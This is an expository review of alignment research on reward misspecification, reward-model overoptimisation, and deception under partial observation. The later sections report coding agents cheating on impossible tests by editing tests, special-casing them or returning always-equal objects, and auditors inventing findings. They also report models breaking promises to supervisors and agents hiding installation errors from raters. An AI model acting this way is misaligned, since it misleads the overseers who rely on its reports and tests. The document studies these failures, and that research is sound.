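A large company could easily collect 2.3 million bits. Collecting 2.3 trillion bits would require each of eight billion people to answer about 290 questions. If the bits come from comparisons, the requirement becomes prohibitive around an attainability of one in a billion. Real answers overlap and contain mistakes, so the practical limit probably comes sooner.

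The bits can also come from sources other than comparisons, including anything people have written about what they want, provided the proxy uses it. A 290-gigabyte file isn't large by computer storage standards, but most of the bits in an ordinary file of that size would not be information about people's values.

D depends much less on b than on attainability. If b falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, D rises only from 2.3 to 9.0 bits.

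Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome here is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They say that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need a contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes.

This estimate is hard to get from the theorem. D depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one record in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one takes about seven bits, however long the records are. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Since the theorem assumes that attainability and value are unrelated, safe records would have to be about this rare even among the futures that the agent could bring about. Nobody has measured a or b for a real system, so developers can't yet use the theorem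 to work out whether they are short of bits.

### Goldilocks' law

A designer with too few bits can still make some use of them by limiting the agent. Suppose the wedding date is now fixed, and the couple's instructions name a single venue. The named venue is right one time in ten and otherwise a random unsuitable one, so the instructions carry only 0.2 bits. A planner who always follows them succeeds 10% of the time, much less often than one who picks a venue at random.

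The planner could instead pick an agency at random, giving extra weight to those that book the named venue. The table shows how often this leads to a suitable venue. It also includes results for better instructions, which are right three times in ten.

| Weight on agencies that book the named venue | Right 10% of the time (0.2 bits) | Right 30% of the time (1.1 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignore the instructions) | 60% | 60% |
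| 5 | 62% | 68% |
| 30 | 58% | 67% |
| 100 | 49% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 38% |
| No limit (always follow them) | 10% | 30% |

Moderate weight helps because a correct name directs the planner to 150 agencies, while a wrong name adds weight to only one. With enough weight, that one agency outweighs all the others.

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' law*, generalises the upper part of the table. It requires finite sets of policies and outcomes. The agent is the one from Ortega and colleagues that is penalised for using information. Here it maximises the proxy and starts from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. Its optimisation pressure is λ, which was α in their formula, and the weight in the table is e^λ.

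The theorem guarantees that for any budget of bits above zero, some proxy within the budget and some positive λ together beat the contemporary value. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies, which look equally good beforehand, sometimes differ in true value.

The proof uses a very faint copy of the true reward, r̂ = η × r\* + noise. The noise is normally distributed and independent of everything else. Making η small brings the information as close to zero as one likes. With λ = 0, the agent achieves exactly the contemporary value. As λ starts to rise, the agent's true value changes at a rate of

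η × the expected variance of true value among the starting policies.

This is positive whenever those policies can differ, so a small enough amount of pressure must help.

The theorem proves that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it doesn't give a method for finding them. In the table, a weight of 30 makes the weaker instructions harmful, while the better ones still help. To choose the weight, the planner has to know how often the instructions are right, which is itself information about what the couple wants. With the weaker instructions, even the best weight adds only two percentage points.

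The starting distribution also has to be good. Any policy outside it carries an infinite penalty, so the agent can only shift probability among policies that were already harmless on average. Quantilizers depend on their base distribution in a similar way.

### Generalising from one outcome to another

The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes is extreme. Under it, knowing that someone dislikes one blackout would not help a designer predict whether they would dislike another. The designer therefore has to supply information about every relevant outcome separately, which accounts for most of the bits.

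Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption. It divides outcomes into known categories and assumes that outcomes in a category share the same true reward, while different categories remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that a becomes the highest expected attainability of any category. An agent reaches a category if it brings about any outcome in it.

How much this helps depends on whether similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. Suppose each category contains a million outcomes, and each outcome is attainable one time in a million. If the outcomes are attainable independently of each other, the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given category 63% of the time, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. If the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable, the requirement stays at 2.3 million bits.

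For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues assume that similar outcomes are attainable together and that the world is deterministic. They conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. But people often care about broad categories of outcome that a competent agent can reach reliably. For example, "the electricity stays on all year" covers an enormous number of possible sensor records. A good operator could usually produce some record in that category, even though no agent could produce one exact record on demand. If people cared about nothing else, a few bits would be enough to specify a safe objective.

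People do care about other things, such as the price of electricity and the safety of the workers. Each further concern divides the category into smaller ones that are harder to reach. The number of bits required therefore depends on how finely people's values divide up the world, compared with how precisely the agent can steer it. An agent with more control can reach any given category more often, which lowers the minimum number of bits. If every venue were free on every date, the couple would need to name only one.

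### What is possible and what people want

Theorem 1 also assumes that the set of attainable results is unrelated to the true reward. It allows policies to be related to rewards, which is why a blind choice of agency can do well.

In practice, people form many of their wishes by seeing what is possible. If the venues that suit the couple are free on more dates than most, a few names will cover many dates, and the instructions can be shorter. But if other couples have already booked the best venues, the couple needs a longer list. The theorem covers neither case, and it isn't obvious which is more common for the things people want from AI.

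### An objective fixed in advance

With a million possible dates, the couple has to send at least 2.3 million bits of instructions beforehand. If they can wait until they know the date, 2.3 bits are enough. Almost all of the extra bits prepare for situations that never arise.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the objective in advance is clearly not the best approach. They imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and it edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. A designer who saw either trick could rule it out, but the theorem applies when the designer has to rule out every such trick before the agent starts.

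They therefore propose that the agent keep learning what people want while it acts, by receiving feedback and asking about outcomes it is unsure of. As with the periodic revision of the objective that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied, the agent may do lasting damage before anyone steps in. A planner who phones the couple about the date needs very little information from them, but the answer doesn't help if the planner has already paid for the wrong venue.

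Many AI systems don't fit the model in another way. Developers often stop training early and deploy the system without further changes, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system would still behave as if it were maximising an objective.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Two other results also set minimum amounts of information for aligning AI with people, but they count different things. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studied how many bits a group of people and AI systems must exchange to agree. There are N agents and M tasks, each with a function that gives every possible state a value from 0 to 1. For every task, any two agents must end up with estimates of the function's value that differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi's general lower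 bound grows in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the proof. Each agent holds a private random number, and the function is their sum on a fixed scale. If one agent sends another t bits about its number, they agree with probability at most 2ε × 2^t. To agree with probability at least 1 − δ, they therefore need at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits, which is about 5.5 bits for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1.

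The proof then adds up the bits needed for each pair of agents, which gives the N². But one message can serve many pairs. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, and the sum comes to about 27,000 bits. Suppose 99 agents each send a rounded 14-bit number to the remaining agent, who sends a rounded total back to each. All of them then agree after fewer than 3,000 bits. The proof therefore supports a number of bits that grows with the number of tasks, but not with the square of the number of agents.

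Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people should settle on a small set of objectives. The general bound supports this rather weakly. It is only a few bits for two agents and one task, however many states the world has, and would be a few thousand bits for a thousand tasks.

A stricter bound in the AAAI paper does grow with the number of states. It applies to agents who start with different beliefs, change them only gradually with each bit, and reach a shared starting point by a particular method. Nayebi also shows that agents who learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling can need exponentially many samples to find a very rare difference. Nayebi infers from these results that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large worlds. The sampling proof establishes only the narrower claim that random checks can miss a rare danger. Nayebi's practical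 advice, to concentrate oversight on the situations where safety matters most, depends only on this narrower claim.

### The capacity of human feedback

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human feedback as a communication channel. A person turns what they want into a judgement, then expresses it as a rating or some other signal. Each stage can lose information, so the signal carries at most C bits, where C is the smaller of the two stages' capacities.

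Suppose the person wants one of M equally likely things. Giving them the right one costs nothing, and giving them any other costs 1. Cao uses Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from limited information, to show that the average cost is at least

1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

With a capacity of 2 bits, the learner is wrong at least 70% of the time when there are 1,000 possibilities and at least 85% of the time when there are a million. Reducing its error rate to 10% requires at least 8 bits for 1,000 possibilities and 17 bits for a million.

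Cao stresses that the bound doesn't depend on the number of labels in the dataset, so more labels alone can't overcome it. This is true in the model because each example has a new target, and the learner gets only one piece of feedback about each target. If people want the same thing in every example, the information can accumulate. Ten labels of 2 bits each can carry up to 20 bits about a fixed target, while telling 1,000 possibilities apart takes only 10. The limit then disappears, unless the same information is missing from every label.

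| | What the bits describe | What makes the requirement grow |
|---|---|---|
| Marklund and colleagues | The true reward, sent before the agent acts | Less attainable outcomes, rarer safe ones |
| Nayebi | Private knowledge about the state of each task | More tasks, tighter agreement |
| Cao | What a person wants in one example | More possible targets |

The three results are compatible, but none confirms another's numbers. In Nayebi's model, the agents already share the function and need to agree only on its value, so they could satisfy the bound while the function omits something important. In Cao's model, the learner has to identify a target but doesn't have to prepare for outcomes that may turn out unattainable.

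They also suggest different remedies. A company can get past Cao's limit by combining millions of ratings of stable preferences, but it may still have too few bits for an agent that faces a trillion unforeseen situations. Asking people once the situation is known would greatly reduce the number of bits needed. It would do little for Cao's learner, which already knows the situation but has only a single narrow answer to work from.

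## Language models trained against a learned reward

Companies that collect ratings from many people often fit a reward model to them, then train a language model to score well on it. Researchers have repeated this process with different amounts of data and optimisation pressure to measure how the gap between this proxy and the true objective grows.

The ratings usually record which of two answers a person preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

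1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers can then maximise the score in two main ways. Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N answers without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

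### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the score on the true objective changes as either method optimizes the proxy harder. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Each smaller model served as the proxy objective for a language model, and the gold model scored the language model's answers.

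The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score R well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence, in nats, between the trained language model and its starting point:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R starts at zero. The number α controls the early improvement and β the decline, and both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. They think the reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong very close to the starting point, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

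The best-of-N formula can be written as αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, and returns to zero when d = 4, or 16 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which reaches 4 nats at about 147 answers and 16 nats at about 24 million.

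The same method gives a peak for reinforcement learning at d = e^(α/β − 1). The last column below uses invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.24.

| KL divergence (nats) | Answers to choose from | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.07 |

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 20 nats and doesn't return to zero until 148. In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. A language model can change in many ways unrelated to the reward, and all of them add to the divergence. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the curves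 looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the best-of-N formula, halving β doubles the peak score and quadruples the KL divergence at which the peak occurs. With half the β, the invented curve would peak at 24 million answers instead of 147.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

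Gao and colleagues found that the size of the language model mattered less than one might expect when they compared a model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

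In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty let the language model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but did not improve the gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. This is compatible with the modest gain from a KL penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, because they tuned the penalty on the true reward, which amounts to knowing when to stop. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

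Collecting new labels during training should help more. If a developer divides the training into k equal stages and fits a new reward model before each, the reinforcement learning formula implies an extra gold score of

β × d × ln k.

At the peak of the invented curve, four stages would add about 1.5 to a score of 1.08. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation and expect it to fail if the stages become too short.

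The decline in the gold score is evidence that values and errors are not both independent and normally distributed. If they were, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length. The language model then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

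### How far a gold model can stand in for people

Researchers can use a gold model as the source of labels for a learned reward and measure how the two diverge. The gold model's judgements are consistent and cost almost nothing, so researchers can plot the whole curve of this divergence and repeat the experiment with different amounts of data.

Comparing a proxy with the gold standard can't show how far the labels themselves are from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball. A proxy that copied those human judgements perfectly would have no gap by the gold standard, even though the hand hadn't grasped the ball.

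The gold model was also trained on a limited set of human choices, so its scores may be wrong for the strange answers that heavy optimisation produces. The measured gap will be too small if the proxy makes the same errors, and the measured decline will be too steep if the gold model scores unusual but good answers too low. The experiment is therefore better evidence that quality rises and then falls than of exactly where it peaks.

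Later work has found similar curves in other setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Gao's reinforcement learning formula still fitted when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new formula that accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

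Both replications still use a language model as the judge. Gui and colleagues avoided this by testing on problems with known right answers, and they found that high scores seldom came with below-average accuracy at ordinary levels of selection. A developer using best-of-N may therefore never reach the peak, while a long reinforcement learning run can go well past it.

### The best reward for a given KL divergence

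Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the highest average reward that any method can reach for a given KL divergence. The best policy follows Ortega and colleagues' formula, with the base model's probabilities π₀ as the prior and the strength of the KL penalty, λ, in place of 1/α:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Lowering λ moves this policy along the *frontier*, the curve of best possible rewards.

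Taking logarithms gives ln(π/π₀) = r/λ − ln Z. Now average both sides over the trained model's answers, and subtract the same average over the base model's answers. The constant ln Z cancels, and what remains is

gain in reward = λ × (KL divergence of π from π₀ + KL divergence of π₀ from π).

If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the two divergences are equal and the gain is σ√(2 × KL).

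A second formula lets a developer predict the gain before training. Training multiplies the probability of answer y by w(y) = e^(r(y)/λ)/Z. The average of any quantity g, such as the true reward, therefore changes by the average of w × g minus the average of g, with both averages taken over the base model's answers. Because w averages 1 over those answers, this change equals the covariance of g and w under the base model. The developer can estimate it from the base model's answers alone. In the experiments, fewer than a thousand answers per question were usually enough, though estimates converged more slowly when the penalty was weak.

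The covariance formula also explains how a proxy can make the result worse. The *residual* is the proxy score minus the gold score. Training on the proxy instead of the gold reward multiplies each answer's probability by e^(residual/λ), before rescaling.

Suppose a language model gives ordinary answers 60% of the time, good ones 39.9% and misleading ones 0.1%. Their true values are 0, 1 and −2. The proxy scores the first two kinds correctly but gives misleading answers a 3, so their residual is 5. Before training, the average true value is 0.40.

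| λ | Extra factor for misleading answers | Share of misleading answers | True value, trained on the proxy | True value, trained on the gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.4% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 148 | 1.2% | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 485 million | 88% | −1.64 | 0.97 |

Each time λ halves, the extra factor is squared. The misleading answers are so rare at first that the proxy does nearly as well as the gold reward, but they then quickly become the majority.

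The formula is exact, but using it requires knowing the residuals. In this example, a sample of 500 answers from the base model would contain no misleading ones about 61% of the time, and an estimate based on such a sample would show true value improving as λ decreases to 0.25. A large residual is harmless if the overrated answers are still good.

Averaging several reward models can reduce the residuals. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if n reward models have independent errors that average zero, the language model's true reward approaches what training on the gold reward would give, with a shortfall that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Reward models built from the same base model tend to share errors, which averaging doesn't remove. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also attribute the residuals to the form of the data. Comparisons record which answer a person preferred but not by how much, so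 a reward model can fit them perfectly and still have very large residuals.

The experiments compared best-of-N with three common training methods on summarising Reddit posts and avoiding harmful answers. Best-of-N came close to the frontier at every N up to about 10,000, while the training methods fell well short. The same reward was used for training and scoring, so the results measure only how efficiently each method raises its own objective. If that objective is a flawed proxy, a more efficient method also reaches the harmful part of the curve at a smaller KL divergence.

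### Coding agents and impossible tests

Many current models learn from automatic graders, such as software tests or another language model's verdict, instead of a reward model fitted to human choices. These graders can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover bad behaviour. When the reward scored how concerning each investigation looked or whether it found a planted behaviour, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same target were more robust. False alarms stayed rare only when training also included targets with nothing to find.

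In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) detected this kind of behaviour in coding agents without a gold model. They took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers to the same input. The researchers told the agent to follow the specification, and to stop and report any faulty tests. The agent can pass only by violating these instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

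LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained problems, while SWE-bench involves changes to large software projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench and 76% of those from SWE-bench. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, OpenAI's o3 49% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50%. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or that counted how often the tests called a function and changed its answer accordingly. One method was to return an object that counted as equal to anything.

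The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the shorter problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when told to implement the specification and pass all the tests, but on only 1% when told to stop if a test was wrong. With the stricter wording, o3 still cheated on 33%. On SWE-bench, the looser wording raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54% to 66%.

Changes to the setup were more effective there. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved their normal performance and stopped one form of cheating. Letting agents quit and flag the task for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

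These rates don't show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists, since every task was impossible. Zhong and colleagues also tested finished models, so the experiment can't show that training on tests caused the behaviour. The low rates with an exit option suggest that some of the cheating came from having no other way to finish. But the agents already had instructions to stop, and these three models still made the tests pass about half the time on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

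### Beliefs about the grader

An agent that cheats on tests may have learned a few specific tricks, and it may also have learned a more general tendency to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this general tendency *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect from the outside, because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what helps users.

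One method tests whether a model favors its grader by changing what the model believes about that grader. Researchers train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, describing a grader that prefers one thing and users or developers who prefer the opposite. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies' behavior differs in the direction of the preferences attributed to the grader, the model is favoring the grader's preferences over those of the users or developers.

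This method works only if the authorities' preferences conflict. In early trials with documents about a single authority, models often assumed that the other authorities wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour did not show whom they were trying to please. To check the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four evaluations the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

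They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. One set of tests used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, developers or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two. Behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

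Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing its task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

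In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded task completion hardly changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed it greatly. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might conclude that the model valued its promises. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

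Training a model to cheat had a comparable effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, both open models.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the trend. Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run at OpenAI, so their numbers may not be typical of reinforcement learning.

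### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

One possible explanation for such differences is the variety of training tasks. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model produces, so how often a behaviour occurs matters as well as how much reward it earns. For a common training method, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the increase in a behaviour's log-weight per round of training as proportional to π × A, where π is the fraction of answers in which the behaviour appears and A is its average reward advantage. Predictions from both quantities were more accurate than predictions from the starting frequency alone.

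Suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind appears in 10% of the answers to that kind, or 0.1% of all answers. A general strategy, reasoning about what the grader will reward, appears in 0.2% of answers on every kind of task and earns the same advantage. Training then reinforces the general strategy twice as much as the trick. With only ten kinds of task, the trick would appear in 1% of all answers, and training would reinforce it five times as much as the general strategy.

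This calculation assumes that what the model learns on one kind of task carries over to the others. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, develops a similar idea in a mathematical toy model. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, no matter how rare it is at the start, but the rarer it is, the more variety is needed. The post presents this as a hypothesis about real training.

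Testing whether task variety increases reward-seeking requires a way to separate the causes of a change in behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Measuring these pressures in runs that differ only in their mix of tasks could show whether variety has this effect or whether the total amount of training matters more.

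## Human raters who see only part of what happened

Like the traffic committee whose cameras all pointed at the highway, raters can misjudge an agent because they lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what an agent learns when the people rating it see only part of what happened and fill in the rest from their beliefs.

### The return that raters infer

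As the agent works, the world passes through a sequence of states. Each state has a true reward, and the total over a sequence s is its *return*, G(s). The agent sees each state, but the rater sees only an observation of it, such as a line in a log. Several states can produce the same observation.

From the observations o, the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability that sequence s is what really happened. The rater values the observations at their expected return under this belief and chooses between two sets of observations by the Bradley–Terry rule. Standard training ignores this step and treats the rater as having seen everything. It therefore learns to value each sequence at

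G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where O(s) is what the rater sees of s, and the sum runs over all possible sequences s′. Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average G_obs. Given unlimited comparisons, and observations that depend only on the state, training favours the policy with the highest J_obs, which is the one whose results look best to the rater.

There would be no gap for a rater who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the world, because that rater could work out J without observing anything. Nobody who rates AI systems is in this position.

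### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each error is zero if there is no excess. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, both relative to the truly best policy.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and also looks better to raters. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but also a lower true return. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but the agent does worse at the task. The paper's example is a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week and spends the whole hour going through last week's work. The supervisor learns more about that work, but the two have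 no time left to plan the next steps.

Suppose that training picks a policy that isn't truly optimal, and that the truly best policy doesn't have the highest J_obs. The theorem states that the chosen policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For every sequence, G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

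J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation.

The chosen policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J. Its overestimation minus its underestimation must therefore be higher, by at least the true return it loses. So either overestimation rose, which counts as deceptive inflation because J_obs also rose, or underestimation fell, which counts as overjustification because J fell.

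The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and "deceptive" here doesn't imply an intention to deceive. It classifies the ways training can go wrong when raters see only part of what happened, but it doesn't establish how often these failures occur or how much harm they do.

### An agent that can hide its errors

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. The rater reads only the log. The drivers are worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, or it can add an instruction that discards error messages. A success appears in the log either way, but a failure doesn't appear if error messages are discarded. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r because people dislike hidden failures.

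If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. The rater assigns probability h to a hidden failure. Suppose r = 1, h = 0.5, and CUDA installs successfully half the time. The rater then values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Return as raters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
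| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Showing errors gives the best true result, but raters score hiding them higher. A visible failure brings the total to −4. A hidden failure brings it to −5, but it looks like −2 to the raters. They overestimate each hidden failure by 3, or 1.5 on average over all attempts, so this is deceptive inflation.

More suspicious raters would help only if they were very suspicious. Training selects hidden errors whenever h is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here, so a rater who believes that four in five silent logs conceal a failure would still reward concealment. If people disliked hidden failures much more (r = 20), a suspicion of just over 20% would be enough.

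Suspicion can also backfire. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten and h is 0.9.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Return as raters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, errors shown | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The agent should stop, but to the raters a silent log now looks like a serious failure that the agent has hidden. Training instead selects an installation that fails nine times in ten, because the raters can see that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification. In this setting, no value of h leads training to the right policy, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping. It produces the same silent log as stopping when the installation fails, and a visible success when the installation works.

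In a second example, the default log leaves out successes rather than failures. An agent that has installed Python can stop there or also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. If it installs NumPy, it can keep the default log or ask for a long report that also shows successes, which people would rather not read. Stopping is worth 0. A successful installation is worth 5 with the default log and 4 with the long report, and a failed one is worth −1 with either. If the installation succeeds half the time, it is worth 2 on average with the default log and 1.5 with the long report.

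Suppose a rater who finds no mention of NumPy believes with probability t that the agent installed it quietly, and so values silence at 5t. Training then favors stopping if t is above 0.3 and the long report if t is below 0.3. An agent that stops gets credit for an installation it never attempted. Training never favors quiet installation, because stopping produces the same silence without the risk of a visible failure. Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated ratings over a range of penalties and beliefs, and the agents switched policies at almost exactly the calculated thresholds.

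### Recovering the true return

In these examples, the ratings are consistent with what people want, but training wrongly assigns the score for a log with no messages to whatever the agent actually did. A learning algorithm given the rater's beliefs could instead search for a return function that, when averaged over those beliefs, explains the rater's choices.

Lang and colleagues proved exactly how much such a learner can find out. Given unlimited choices, a return function G̃ fits them if and only if

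G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. For every set of observations, G′ must average zero under the rater's beliefs. It must also be possible to produce G′ by attaching a reward to each state and adding these up along the sequence. In the notation of linear algebra, G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ turns rewards into returns. This set is the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the learner recovers the true return up to a constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best.

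The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though silence after the Python installation has two possible explanations and the ratings give only a weighted average of their values. The learner can calculate the value of stopping after Python from three outcomes that raters identify correctly. It takes the value of installing Python and then failing with NumPy, adds the value of doing nothing, and subtracts the value of failing with NumPy without Python. The rewards of all other states cancel, which leaves only those of the stopping sequence. The learner can then use the weighted average to calculate the value of a quiet success.

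Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely. Adding 10 to the value of success with errors hidden and subtracting 10 from the value of ordinary success would leave every rating unchanged. With even odds of success, hiding errors would then seem to be worth 8 and showing them −1.5. More ratings cannot rule out these values, so the learner needs other evidence or a cautious way to choose among the returns that fit the ratings.

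In simulations of four settings, two from each example, standard training never found the best policy. A learner with the correct belief model found it in three settings, but in the fourth it still hid CUDA errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ambiguity was present there too.

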